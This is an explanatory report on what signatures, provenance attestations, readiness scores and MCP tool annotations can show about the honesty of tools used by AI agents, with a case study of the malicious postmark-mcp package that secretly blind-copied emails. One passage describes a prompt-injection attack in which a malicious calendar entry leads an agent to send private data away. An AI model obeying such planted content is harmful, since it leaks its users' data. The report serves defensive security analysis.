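# What attestation and trust checks can establish about the tools and plugins AI agents use

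## How agents use outside tools, and what a signed statement about a tool can say

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a user's goal by choosing actions and carrying them out. The model only produces text, so to send an email or query a database, the agent calls a tool, which is a function outside the model. Often someone other than the agent's maker wrote the tool. To judge whether it does what it is supposed to do, users rely on verified publisher names, version numbers, digital signatures, build records, marketplace scans and readiness checks (tests of whether a tool is fit for reliable operation). Each of these supports a specific claim about a tool, but rarely the claim that the tool is honest.

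Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an agent's application list and call tools offered by a separate program, called a server. The AI company Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024, and the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation now governs it, according to *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026). The paper reports more than 10,000 active servers and 177,000 registered tools in early 2026. It also cites a survey in which the share of tools that can change something in the outside world, rather than only read from it, rose from 27% to 65% in about fifteen months. By July 2026, MCP's main developer kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Agents also use plugins, which are installable add-ons, and skills, which are add-ons made up mostly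 of written instructions, often with scripts.

### What happens when an agent calls a tool

The host is the application, such as a coding assistant, that runs the agent. The MCP server is the program that offers the tools. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host creates a component called a client for each server, which communicates only with that server.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) illustrates the sequence with a weather tool. First, the host connects to the server. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the July 2026 revision removed the previously required opening handshake, so a client can now begin with its first request. That request is usually for the tool list. The server replies with an entry for each tool. The weather tool's entry has a name, "get_weather", a one-line description, and a schema that requires every call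 to include a location. The host passes these entries to the model as text. When the user asks about the weather in New York, the model picks the tool and fills in the location, and the client sends the call. The server returns a line of text saying that it is 72°F and partly cloudy. The host feeds that text back to the model, which either answers the user or calls another tool.

Everything the model knows about the tool in this exchange came from the server, which wrote both the description and the result. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, calls the tool list "self-asserted" and points out that the typical host shows all of it to the model. The list can change later, and the specification recommends, but does not require, that a server notify clients that have subscribed to such changes.

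The host has access to the tool list, the arguments it sends and the answer it gets, but these messages don't show what the server did in between. A weather server that sells the user's location returns the same line of text as one that discards the request after answering it. The specification recommends that hosts show users a tool's inputs before the call and ask them to confirm sensitive operations. This helps users see what is about to leave the host, but the prompt cannot show what happens to the data after that.

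### Local and remote servers

A local server is a process that the host launches on the user's machine. A remote server runs on someone else's machine, and the host reaches it over the web. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) specifies that messages mean the same in both arrangements, but the user's position is quite different.

With a local server, the user has a copy of the program. An expert can read it, compare it with a known copy, refuse updates or run it in a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses it can reach. But the program also runs close to the user's data. *From unknown to verified*, a post by Stacklok, a security company that sells software for running MCP servers, warns that launching a third-party server means executing a stranger's code, and that the common launch commands download that code at launch. MCP is designed so that the host keeps the full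 conversation and gives each server only what it needs. This limits what the host sends, but it doesn't stop an unconfined server from reading the user's files directly.

A remote server receives only what the host sends it. But the user has no copy of its code, and the operator can replace that code between calls without changing the tool list. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends local servers for private data. The recommendation is sound but limited, because a local server can pass its calls on to a remote service, which again hides some of the behaviour from the user.

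### Hashes, signatures and attestations

A hash is a short string computed from a file by a mathematical function. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one character gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files share a hash under a modern hash function, so a hash can be used to identify a file's content, though not to judge whether that content is any good.

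A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer computes the signature from the message and a private key. Anyone with the message, the signature and the matching public key can then check whether someone who held the private key signed exactly that message. Software authors have long signed their packages this way. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) notes that a thief can steal the key, and that the signature gives no verifiable link between the published package and its source code.

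A bare signature also doesn't specify what the signer is claiming. It could mean "I made this" or "I tested this", and SLSA's *Software attestations* explains that the signer and verifier have to agree on which. An attestation removes this ambiguity by writing the claim out. It is a signed statement with three parts: a subject (the thing the statement is about), a claim about that subject (called a predicate in the technical literature) and a signature that identifies the signer.

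Provenance is a record of where a piece of software came from and how someone built it, and it is the most common claim for an attestation to carry. Stacklok published the provenance checks that its launcher, ToolHive, applies to GitHub's own MCP server. An attestation that satisfies them comes apart like this:

| Part | Content in this example | What a verifier learns |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The hash of one container image (a program packaged with the files it needs) | Which exact content the statement concerns |
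| Claim | The image came from GitHub's official repository for the server, through the build script "docker-publish.yml", on a machine that GitHub hosts | Where the image came from and what process produced it |
| Signer | That build script's identity, under a certificate tied to GitHub's build service | Who made the statement |

Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a widely used format for signed statements, verifiers match a statement's subject to a file purely by hash. A harmful file therefore fails the match even if it has the right name, while a renamed copy of the right file still passes.

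None of the three parts describes what the server does when a call arrives. A developer with access to the repository could add a line that copies every request to a private address. If the usual script then built the image, the new image would get its own accurate attestation.

Pinning means fixing the exact version or content of the software that may run. Pinning to a version number means trusting the publisher not to put different content under the same number. Pinning to a hash does not require this trust, because different content would have a different hash. With a remote server, the user has no program file to pin, and the host can only record the tool list and notice when it changes, if it has nothing but the messages to go on.

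A trust posture is the set of standing rules by which a user or organisation admits tools, limits what they may do and checks them again later. ToolHive, for example, has three settings for checking provenance: skip the check, warn on failure, or block on failure. Stacklok gives the middle setting as the default, so a server that fails the check still starts. Many users have no explicit posture. According to a post by Model Context Protocol (2026) on how tools describe their own behaviour, most host applications treat installation as the sign of trust and draw no finer distinctions.

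### What honest behaviour means

A tool behaves honestly when it does what its description states with the data and permissions it receives, and does nothing else in secret. This standard concerns conduct, so a tool with a component that quietly collects passwords is dishonest even if its author meant well. A tool that discloses that it stores every query is honest, even if few people would want it. An email tool that delivers a message written to trick the model is also honest, though the result may be dangerous. The vaguer a tool's description is, the harder it becomes to say what counts as hidden.

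Honesty is easy to confuse with three other properties that are easier to check.

A tool's identity is who made or runs it. Metere observes that a web certificate shows only that the host reached the address it asked for, and that a certificate for a hostile address is as valid as any other.

Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the content. A harmful tool has integrity if it reaches the user exactly as its author wrote it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification that grades the integrity of software builds, states that it does not address organisations that intentionally produce malicious software.

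A reliable tool answers in time, handles errors and gives the same service from one day to the next. Reliability is separate from honesty. A weather tool that is down every other day may be entirely honest, while one that never fails may sell every location it receives.

These properties have some bearing on honesty. A known publisher has a reputation to lose and can be reached with complaints. Integrity lets a user apply an earlier finding to a new copy. If an expert reviewed the source code, and the build record shows that this file came from that source, then the review still applies to the file. This is the central purpose of SLSA. But the evidence of honesty in that case comes from the review, so integrity provides none if nobody reviewed the code.

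### From a signed statement to an honest tool

A user can infer from a signed statement about a tool that the tool is behaving honestly now only if six premises hold. Each of the nine public cases that follow, some incidents and some experiments, tests one or more of these premises.

1. The right party signed. A signature check confirms that some key made the signature, and the verifier has to know in advance whose key it ought to be. This is why ToolHive's entry for GitHub's server lists the expected repository and build script. Without such an expectation, a stranger's valid signature would pass. A stolen key, or a stolen account that can order a signature, defeats the premise even where the expectation is right.

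2. The statement is true. As SLSA puts it, the signature on an attestation "only denotes who created the attestation". A signer can lie or make a mistake. A build service that automatically records what it ran is a better witness than an author who types the record by hand, but it is still a witness, and someone who controls the service can make it record falsehoods.

3. The statement is about the code that actually runs. For a local program, a user can hash the file and compare. Even then the program may fetch more code once it has started, and the original hash does not cover that. For a remote server there is no file to compare. Hardware attestation, in which a chip in the distant machine signs evidence of what code the machine loaded, is an attempt to fill the gap.

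4. The statement covers the behaviour that matters. "This image came from this repository" is a claim about origin, and "our scanner found nothing" is a claim about a scanner. Both can be true of a tool that steals data. GitHub's *Artifact attestations* warns its own users that an attestation is no guarantee that the software is secure. It links them to the source code and build instructions, and they have to judge those for themselves.

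5. The statement still holds. A statement describes a tool at the time of signing. The NSA warns that an MCP server which users have already approved can often change its capabilities or its access to data without a new approval, so that a benign service may later reach sensitive resources and trigger no review. Security researchers call a change from honest to harmful behaviour after admission (the decision to let an agent use a tool) a rug pull.

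6. Someone checks it. Attestations bring no security benefit until somebody verifies them, as GitHub also tells its users. The check has to happen before the tool runs, against the right expectations, and a failure has to have some consequence. A warning that nobody reads does not meet this condition.

A tool can be honest even if nobody has verified anything, but the user then has no reason to believe it. Similarly, if any premise of the argument fails, the signed statement is no longer evidence that the tool is honest, but that alone doesn't make the tool dishonest.

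Doubts about the premises also compound. If each of the six has a 95% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all of them hold is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. These figures are illustrative, and real premises will not be equally strong. Cryptography can make the link between a key and a message, or between a hash and a file, close to certain, but it does much less to establish whether a claim is true or how much it covers. The whole argument can be no more probable than its weakest premise, so a stronger signature adds little when the doubt is about what the tool does.

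## Readiness scores and the labels tools give themselves

A tool's definition, which is its entry in the server's tool list, is the easiest part to examine before use. It provides two kinds of signal. A readiness score grades how well the definition equips an agent to call the tool reliably. Annotations are labels the server attaches to describe the tool's behaviour, such as "read-only". A host can easily get both without running the tool, but they are weak evidence of honesty.

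### How the readiness score works

Cisco publishes MCP Scanner, an open-source program that searches MCP servers for malicious tools. Kale (2026) argues in *Why Security Scanning Isn't Enough for MCP Servers* that a tool can pass a security scan and still bring down a company's systems. Kale therefore wrote the Readiness Analyzer, an addition to the scanner that looks for likely causes of such failures.

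Kale's main example is a tool called `execute_query`, defined by a name, the description "Run a database query" and a schema that accepts any text as the query. An agent that calls this tool has no information about how long to wait for an answer, whether to retry after a dropped connection, or what a failure will look like. It might request the whole of a 500-gigabyte table or send queries in a tight loop. Kale says none of these gaps is a security vulnerability but expects all of them to cause failures in production.

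The analyser looks for such gaps with 20 rules in eight categories:

| Category | What the analyser looks for in the definition |
|---|---|
| Time limits | A declared limit that is reasonable for the kind of operation |
| Retries | A cap on repeated attempts, with growing pauses between them |
| Error handling | A format for errors and an account of how the tool can fail |
| Description quality | Enough length and detail, including preconditions, side effects and limits of scope |
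| Input validation | Maximum lengths, permitted values and numeric ranges |
| Operational limits | Limits on call rates, simultaneous calls and resource use |
| Resource management | How the tool closes the connections, files and sessions it opens |
| Safety checks | Whether a write is safe to repeat or possible to undo, and whether long lists come in pages |

The basic version matches text patterns and inspects the schema without ever calling the tool. Users can add their own organisation's rules, or have a language model judge whether the documented error handling would help. Each finding has a severity, from "info" to "high", and the analyser combines the findings into a score from 0 to 100. A tool counts as ready for production if it scores 70 or more. `execute_query` scores 55, while a second example, `get_user`, scores 92, with only a minor finding about its input schema.

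Kale presents the score as a guide to where engineers should spend effort, and it seems useful for that. During code review, someone ran the rules on more than 2,300 skills and found some too noisy, so Kale adjusted the thresholds. But Kale gives no figures on whether tools with high scores later fail less often. Kale also acknowledges that this kind of analysis cannot find a tool that returns plausible data in testing and gets worse under load.

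### A declared time limit is only a declaration

The rule about time limits shows that a tool's definition can be a poor guide to its behavior. The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification does not list a time limit among the fields of a tool definition. It instead recommends that clients set time limits on their calls. A server can therefore follow the specification exactly and still lose points under this rule.

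*MCP Readiness Scanner*, a separate program with similar checks, gives an example of a definition that does have a time limit, set by the extra line "timeout": 30000. A developer could add that line to a tool's definition without changing the code. The analyser would not distinguish a server that ignores its limit from one that keeps to it.

One such line can raise the score substantially. Kale's sample report for `execute_query` contains one high-severity finding, the missing time limit, and two medium-severity findings. If the score is 100 minus a deduction for each finding, and a high-severity finding deducts at least as much as a medium one, the missing limit accounts for at least 15 of the 45 lost points. Declaring a limit would then raise the score to 70 or more, and the tool would be rated ready for production without any change to its code.

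A high readiness score is evidence of honesty only if honest tools earn high scores more often than dishonest ones, and a server that secretly copies every email can declare a time limit as easily as any other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99 in 100 tools are honest and that 60% of honest and dishonest tools alike reach the threshold. A tool that passes is then 99% likely to be honest, the same as before the check. If dishonest developers polish their definitions so that 80% of their tools pass, the figure drops to about 98.7%. A readiness score can therefore be accurate and carry no information about honesty, and a passing score can even be slight evidence of dishonesty.

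The rules on description quality help indirectly, because a definition that spells out side effects and scope gives a reviewer specific claims to check against the code. Cisco's *MCP Scanner* includes a separate scan that uses a language model to look for mismatches between a tool's documentation and its source code. That scan tests whether a description is accurate much more directly than the readiness score does, but it needs the source code, which the user of a remote server usually doesn't have.

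### "Safe: No" over a missing time limit

Kale's article distinguishes readiness from security, but the sample output covers both with a single safety line for each tool. The output comes from a scan that combines the readiness rules with a search for known malicious patterns. The scan marks `execute_query` as "Safe: No" and lists findings about the time limit, the retry limit and the error format. All three are readiness findings, which Kale says are not security vulnerabilities.

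Another sample on Cisco's page for the scanner shows the same verdict for a tool called `execute_system_command`. Three security engines had reported threats in that tool, including command injection and prompt injection (text written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions). Someone who reads only the verdict could not tell this tool, which may be hostile, from the other, which merely lacks some documentation.

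Readers can also misread the positive verdict. `get_user` gets "Safe: Yes", which in this scan means at most that the pattern search and the readiness rules found nothing serious. The tool could send every user record it handles to a stranger and still score 92. Cisco also documents a scan that runs only the readiness rules. If the report for that scan has the same line, it would label tools "Safe: Yes" without checking their security.

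*MCP Readiness Scanner* avoids the problem by reporting only "Production Ready: Yes" or "No" and referring users to Cisco's scanner for security. So the confusion comes from using one word for two reports, and adding a second line to the output would fix it.

Readiness findings matter more when software acts on them. Cisco's DefenseClaw controls which servers, skills and plugins an agent may load, and Cisco's *MCP scanner* documentation lists readiness among the analysers that can supply DefenseClaw's findings. In the example policy in Cisco's *Setup MCP scanner*, a high-severity finding leads DefenseClaw to quarantine the server, disable it and block its installation, while a medium one has no effect. That policy would block an honest database tool over a missing time limit rated "high". DefenseClaw can also log findings without acting on them, and Cisco warns that the program does not prove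 any component to be free of risk. An organisation that wants to block dishonest tools would do better to leave readiness out of the blocking rule and send those findings to its engineers.

### The four behaviour labels in MCP

A readiness score at least comes from someone other than the server. MCP's annotations come from the server itself. They entered the specification in March 2025, and four of them describe behaviour. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the reference for the official C# developer kit, defines them and gives the value that a client should assume when a label is missing:

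| Label | What it describes | Assumed if missing | What a host might do on the opposite value |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing in its environment | False | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes can destroy things as well as add them | True | Leave out the warning |
| `idempotentHint` | A repeated call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
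| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an unpredictable range of outside parties, as a web search does | True | Examine the output less closely |

The defaults are pessimistic, so a host that applies them treats an unlabelled tool as one that changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. A label then makes a difference only if it reduces the host's caution. Labelling a tool destructive changes nothing, because the host already assumes it is, but labelling it read-only may let it run without a confirmation prompt. A dishonest server operator therefore has most reason to falsify the labels that have an effect.

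The specification addresses this by requiring clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The July 2026 version is still current, and the maintainers plan the next for 30 March 2027, according to the Model Context Protocol Blog's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026). None of the changes that Model Context Protocol (2026) lists for the July version concerns annotations.

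That version does add a rule that affects any check based on definitions. A server's tool list must no longer vary between connections, although it may still vary with the caller's credentials. A scanner and a user with different access rights can therefore legitimately receive different lists, and a clean scan doesn't automatically apply to the user's list.

### Whether a label is any use before trust is settled

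*Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), a post on the Model Context Protocol Blog, recounts that Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review of tool annotations how a client could use a label that it knew it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title. The final specification was a compromise in which all the labels are hints, clients should distrust them by default, and each client decides how much weight to give them.

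The compromise is still circular. A host has reason to skip a prompt for a "read-only" tool only if it trusts the label, and because the server supplies the label, the host has reason to trust it only if it already trusts the server. That trust has to come from somewhere else, such as a code review or a contract with the operator, so the label cannot be part of the evidence for it. As Hungerford and colleagues point out, a server can call a tool read-only and delete the user's files.

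This is a sound argument against using labels to decide which servers to trust, but labels are still useful after that decision. A company may have good reason to trust its own internal server and still not know which of the server's forty tools delete things. The labels provide that information, and a host can use it to decide when to ask for approval. In an example from Hungerford and colleagues, a user asks an agent to clean up old files, the agent chooses a tool labelled as destructive, and the host lists the files and asks for confirmation before the tool runs. The prompt protects the user from the agent's mistakes, which can do a lot of damage even with a tool that works as described.

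I think this reply succeeds, but only within limits. A server that deserved trust at admission can change afterwards, and its labels would then lead the host to apply fewer checks when they are most needed. Honest developers also mislabel tools, and even accurate labels leave out much of what a user would want to know. For example, a search tool may be correctly labeled open-world, but that label doesn't show who receives the query or what they do with it.

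Labels on individual tools also can't settle whether a combination of them is dangerous. Hungerford and colleagues discuss software developer Simon Willison's warning about agents that can access private data, read untrusted content and send messages out. An attacker who controls some of that content may be able to trick the model into sending the data away. Researchers demonstrated this with a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that runs code. The calendar server worked as intended in that attack, returning the entry as written. A host could use labels to block open-world tools once a session has accessed private data, but this would work only if the host enforced the block and the labels were correct.

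### Hosts use the labels unevenly

Many servers ship without annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the pessimistic defaults. According to Hungerford and colleagues, as of March 2026 no MCP client let users filter tools by label or showed the labels in its approval prompts. The closest feature in regular use was a read-only mode in GitHub's server, which about 17% of its users had switched on. Developers of autonomous agents tend to find confirmation prompts a nuisance and rely on sandboxes instead. Companies tend to want more than the four existing labels.

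Some hosts err towards caution. In *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, developers complain that ChatGPT marks their tools as "write" and asks for approval on every call, although they labelled the tools read-only. If OpenAI doesn't count those servers as trusted, this is what the specification requires. But the developers find it tedious, and people who have to approve dozens of harmless queries may stop reading the prompts.

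An interest group with members from Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies is now considering further labels. Its charter, published by Model Context Protocol, lists six open proposals and includes the questions of whether labels should be able to change between calls or attach to a tool's results as well as its definition. The group can only make recommendations. Hungerford and colleagues suggest that the group consider whether each proposed label would still be useful if it were wrong on some servers. If not, they recommend enforcing the guarantee elsewhere, such as in the authorisation system or the environment where the tool runs. For example, a network rule can stop a tool from contacting outside addresses regardless of the tool's label.

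## The postmark-mcp package: a borrowed name and a clean record

People often choose a tool because they recognise its name and have heard nothing bad about it. The email tool postmark-mcp had a familiar name and a clean record when it began sending copies of its users' messages to an outside address in September 2025.

### From a copied server to copied emails

Postmark, owned by the software company ActiveCampaign, is a service that companies use to send automated email, such as receipts and password resets. In June 2025 its developers published the source code for an experimental MCP server on GitHub. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the repository to 5 June. The server's four tools could send an email, send an email from a template, list the templates and fetch delivery statistics. In the launch announcement, *Teaching AI to speak email with our new MCP server*, Postmark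 told users to copy the code from GitHub and configure it by hand.

Postmark had not put the server on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, where users can download and start a program with one command. On 15 September someone else published a package there called postmark-mcp, the same name as Postmark's repository. Koi, the security company that discovered the case, reports that the publisher copied Postmark's code. Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 sent email as expected. Version 1.0.16, which the security news site The Hacker News dates to 17 September, added one line that blind-copied outgoing messages to an outside address, without the intended recipients being able to tell.

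Koi's monitoring software flagged the new version. Koi then contacted the publisher, who gave no explanation and deleted the package from npm. Snyk, another security company, reported in *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) that the package was gone by 25 September. The next day it had an entry in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages. The entry, *Malicious code in postmark-mcp (npm)* (2025), marks every version from 1.0.16 onwards as malicious. This fits Snyk's finding that version 1.0.15 was harmless and version 1.0.18 contained the blind copy. Postmark said that it was not involved with the package and that its own services were unaffected.

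Neither the deletion nor the database entry affected packages that were already installed. These kept copying email until users removed them.

Koi wrote that the package copied every email, but in the code that Snyk published, the ordinary sending tool adds the hidden recipient and the template tool does not. A company that happened to send all its password resets from templates would not have had them copied.

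### Two days and 1,643 downloads

Snyk dates the first release to 15 September, which means the package was harmless for only about two days. Koi and Postmark both count fifteen harmless versions, or sixteen if the publisher used every number from 1.0.0 to 1.0.15, so the publisher was releasing a new version every few hours. Koi's report gives the impression of a longer clean record, because it describes developers recommending the package to their teams and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. Postmark's original had been on GitHub for three months by 15 September, but that record belonged to Postmark.

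The reported download figures also differ. Koi gives 1,500 downloads "every single week", while The Hacker News gives 1,643 in total. Both can be right, because the package was on npm for about ten days at most. It could have had 1,500 downloads in one week and the rest in the remaining days. The weekly figure is misleading only if a reader multiplies it by more weeks than the package was available.

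The 1,643 downloads also don't show how many people used the package. npm's *numeric precision matters*, a post on the registry's former blog, explains that npm counts every successful download of a package file, including those by build servers, mirrors (sites that keep a copy of the registry) and robots that analyse every package. Aikido, a security company, estimates that each new version draws 60 to 100 of these automatic downloads. The publisher of postmark-mcp reached version 1.0.18, so there may have been nineteen releases, which would draw between 1,140 and 1,900 automatic downloads. The actual total is within that range, so automatic downloads could account for all of it, although people may well have installed the package.

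Koi's estimate of the stolen email is an extrapolation from the download count. It assumes that 20% of a week's downloads were in active use, that each of those was a separate organisation, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day:

- Low: 1,500 × 0.20 × 10 = 3,000 emails a day
- High: 1,500 × 0.20 × 50 = 15,000 emails a day

Koi admits to guessing and gives no data for the 20% or for the number of emails. If 1,140 of the 1,643 downloads were automatic, about 500 remain, and the same method gives 100 organisations and 1,000 to 5,000 emails a day. If automatic traffic was at the top of Aikido's range, the method gives zero for both. The real number of victims is therefore unknown. Even a few copied emails could do serious damage if one contained a password reset link.

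### What users could see before and after the change

| Signal | Up to version 1.0.15 | From version 1.0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "postmark-mcp", from a publisher outside Postmark | The same |
| Version history | A run of harmless releases over two days | The same run, with harmful releases at the end that looked routine |
| Download count | Growing, with an unknown share of robots | Still growing, to 1,643 |
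| Tool definition | A name and eight inputs, none of them for a blind copy | The same |
| Result of a call | "Email sent successfully!", with the recipient and subject | The same, with no mention of the extra recipient |
| Code | No hidden recipient | A hidden recipient in one tool |

Only the code gave the change away, and people who launch a package by name seldom read its code.

The name was misleading from the first day. On npm, an unprefixed name like this one shows only that the publisher claimed it first. Unclaimed names can attract a lot of traffic. Aikido counted 121,539 downloads in seven months for 128 packages whose names people had been trying to run before the packages existed. Unofficial packages with official-sounding names are also common. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives the example of Slack, which had no official MCP server at the time, although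 the Python registry had packages called slack-mcp-server and slack-mcp-server-v2. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found 408 groups of npm packages whose names differed only in additions such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". In 80.6% of the groups, the packages had different maintainers. Most of those maintainers may be honest, but a user can't tell from the name which of them, if any, works for the company.

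The package's description and author line could also mislead readers. The description was "Universal Postmark MCP server using official SDK". The program did use Postmark's official SDK, a code library for developers, but a hurried reader could think the server itself was official. The author line was probably copied with the code, since the name in it matches an ActiveCampaign email address in Postmark's launch announcement.

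The publisher's own reputation was stronger. Koi describes a software engineer in Paris who used a real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. The same npm account maintained 31 other packages. None of this changed on 17 September. Snyk later advised people to consider removing those packages too, so the publisher's reputation did suffer, but the risk of that had not prevented the copying.

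The download count made the package look established. *SpellBound* (2020), a study of look-alike package names, cites an estimate by npm's creators that a package can get up to 50 downloads a day without any developer installing it. The study counted a package as popular only if it had at least 350 downloads a week, a threshold that excluded about 94% of npm packages. With 1,500 a week, postmark-mcp would have passed that threshold within ten days of its first release.

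Frequent releases can raise a package's download count. Tenable's *Download pumping* describes attackers who publish many harmless versions so that bots will inflate the count. *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (2025) points to ready-made software for raising npm download counts. ReversingLabs warns that even security tools often rely on these counts. There is no evidence that the publisher of postmark-mcp released so many versions for this purpose, but the effect on the count would have been the same.

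The sending tool's definition consisted of its name, `sendEmail`, and eight inputs with short notes such as "Recipient email address". A host that showed the user every input before sending, as the MCP specification recommends, would have shown an accurate list, because the server added the hidden recipient after the call arrived. Neither the model nor the user had a chance to reject it. A readiness score based on the definition would have been identical for both versions. Release 1.0.18 still reported its version to hosts as 1.0.0, so a host that relied on that number would not have detected the change.

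Postmark lets users of its current server add a blind copy, so a blind copy is not suspicious in itself. The copying in postmark-mcp was dishonest because no user had asked for it and the tool's definition did not disclose it.

The successful results were also accurate but incomplete. After each call the tool returned the message's ID, recipient and subject, as Postmark's genuine server does, and the email did go to its recipient. A thousand such results would have been good evidence that the tool was reliable, but they would not have revealed who else was getting the mail. Nor would comparing the tool's answers before and after the change. The evidence was in the email logs, because the package sent its mail through the user's own Postmark account. Koi, Snyk and Postmark all advised users to check those logs.

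### What a clean record is worth

A clean record is evidence that a tool isn't malicious to the extent that malicious tools get bad records. Many start doing harm immediately. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes servers that posed as cryptocurrency exchange tools and launched malware before the agent called any tool. A package like that won't build up a good record if anyone is checking, so a good record is some reason to think a package isn't of this type.

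A clean record does not rule out a publisher who plans to turn harmful later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of 1,000 new tools 980 are honest, 10 are harmful from the start and 10 will turn harmful later. A new tool is then 98% likely to be honest. Once the 10 that were harmful from the start have been detected, 990 tools have clean records and 980 of them, about 99%, are honest. The risk has roughly halved, but all of what remains comes from publishers who are waiting, and more clean days do not reduce it until some of them act.

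The length of a clean record counts for more if the change is unplanned, such as when a publisher sells the package or a thief takes over the account. If that had a 5% chance of happening each day, a tool would get through two days about 90% of the time, but ninety days only about 1% of the time. Ninety clean days would therefore be fair evidence that the daily risk was well below 5%, while two would be almost none. So it matters that the package's record lasted days rather than months. The number of versions doesn't make up for this, since a publisher can release any number in an afternoon.

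Koi could not establish why the publisher made the change. The two-day interval makes it more likely that the publisher planned the change from the start than decided on it later, but it doesn't prove this.

Even a long clean record covers only the versions released so far. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes running the latest version as common practice, and people who did so replaced harmless code with harmful code without making any new decision. Someone who had pinned version 1.0.15 would have kept the harmless code.

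Comparing each new version with the previous one is a better use of the history. The change here was tiny and easy to understand. Koi, which sells such monitoring, reports that its software caught the change as soon as it appeared. But the package may have stayed on npm for up to eight days afterward, so quick detection protected only those who had access to the finding.

### How the MCP Registry verifies a name

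An obvious remedy is a naming system that prevents strangers from using someone else's name. MCP has one in the MCP Registry, an official central list of public servers backed by Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and others. The registry is still in preview. According to Model Context Protocol, it holds only information about servers, such as their names, descriptions and where to get them. The code stays on npm or another package registry.

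Before it accepts an entry, the registry checks two links.

The first is between the publisher and the name. Every name starts with a GitHub account or a web domain written backwards. A server from the GitHub user alice would have a name starting with "io.github.alice/", and one from the owner of example.com would start with "com.example/". The publisher has to log in to the GitHub account or prove control of the domain.

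The second link is between the name and the package. Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* explains that an npm package must contain an `mcpName` field that matches the name in the registry. Only someone with the right to publish the package can add that field, so a stranger can't list Postmark's package as their own.

Neither check involves reading the code. The registry leaves security scanning to the package registries and to the marketplaces that build on its list, and its maintainers can remove malicious entries by hand. This is reasonable for a list meant to stay neutral, but it depends on somebody else doing the scanning. In the postmark-mcp case, the publisher, not npm, took the package down. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company OX found no vetting across 15,465 servers listed on marketplaces. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*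 warns that users may still take a listing in the official registry as a sign that someone has vetted the server.

If the publisher of postmark-mcp had applied for a registry entry, they could have logged in to their own GitHub account, chosen a name consisting of that account followed by "/postmark-mcp", and added the matching field to the package. Both checks would have correctly passed, because the package did come from that account. The word "postmark" would have appeared after the slash, where the registry does not check who is entitled to use it. Two days later, the publisher could have released version 1.0.16 under the same verified name.

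### Flaws in the registry's checks

The checks have sometimes failed. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026) describes a flaw in how the registry checked ownership of container images. To check that an image carries the right name, the registry fetches information from the outside service that stores it. If that service rejected the request because it had received too many, the registry skipped the ownership check and accepted the entry. A publisher could therefore present somebody else's image as the content of their own server. The registry could also skip the check during ordinary busy periods, with no attacker involved. Version 1.7.9 of the registry's software fixed the flaw.

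The developers skipped the check deliberately. GitHub's *GHSA-2V5F-5R6W-P67R* (2026) quotes their code comment explaining that they didn't want to hold up publishers during heavy traffic. For other kinds of package, the registry rejected the entry if the outside service refused. The person who reported the flaw demonstrated it on a local copy, without touching the live registry.

The maintainers rated the severity as low, at 3.5 out of 10. That seems right for the likely damage, since a publisher could misuse the flaw only under their own name, and anyone who installed the image would still get the genuine one. But the registry stored the unchecked entry like any other, so a listing no longer showed that the image's owner had agreed to the link. For anyone using the registry as evidence of that agreement, the flaw is more serious than its rating suggests.

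The registry software had a flaw in how it linked publishers to names, rated medium severity at 4.7. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44428* (2026) explains that someone who controlled a separate installation of the software could gain the right to publish on another installation under a victim's GitHub-based name. Before version 1.7.6 fixed this, an entry beginning "io.github.activecampaign/" would not have shown that ActiveCampaign had published it. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* (2026) lists two more flaws from the same year, one in the registry's public catalogue page and one in the way it contacts a domain to verify it.

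### What a verified name would have settled

A verified publisher name would have shown that postmark-mcp did not come from Postmark, even at version 1.0.0. A user who insisted on a name belonging to Postmark or ActiveCampaign would have rejected the package before it did any harm. No other signal available to an ordinary user was as clear that early.

But the user would have needed to know which name to expect. Postmark had no npm package of its own to compare it with, and it isn't obvious to an outsider that a Postmark tool should carry ActiveCampaign's name. After the incident, Postmark advised users to avoid any package that claims to come from Postmark but doesn't appear in its official documentation. This works because the list of genuine tools comes from the company. Postmark now also publishes its server on npm as "@activecampaign/postmark-mcp", and npm reserves the "@activecampaign"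 prefix for the account that owns it. The launch instructions don't specify a version number, so users still depend on ActiveCampaign to keep malicious code out of future releases and to keep its npm account secure.

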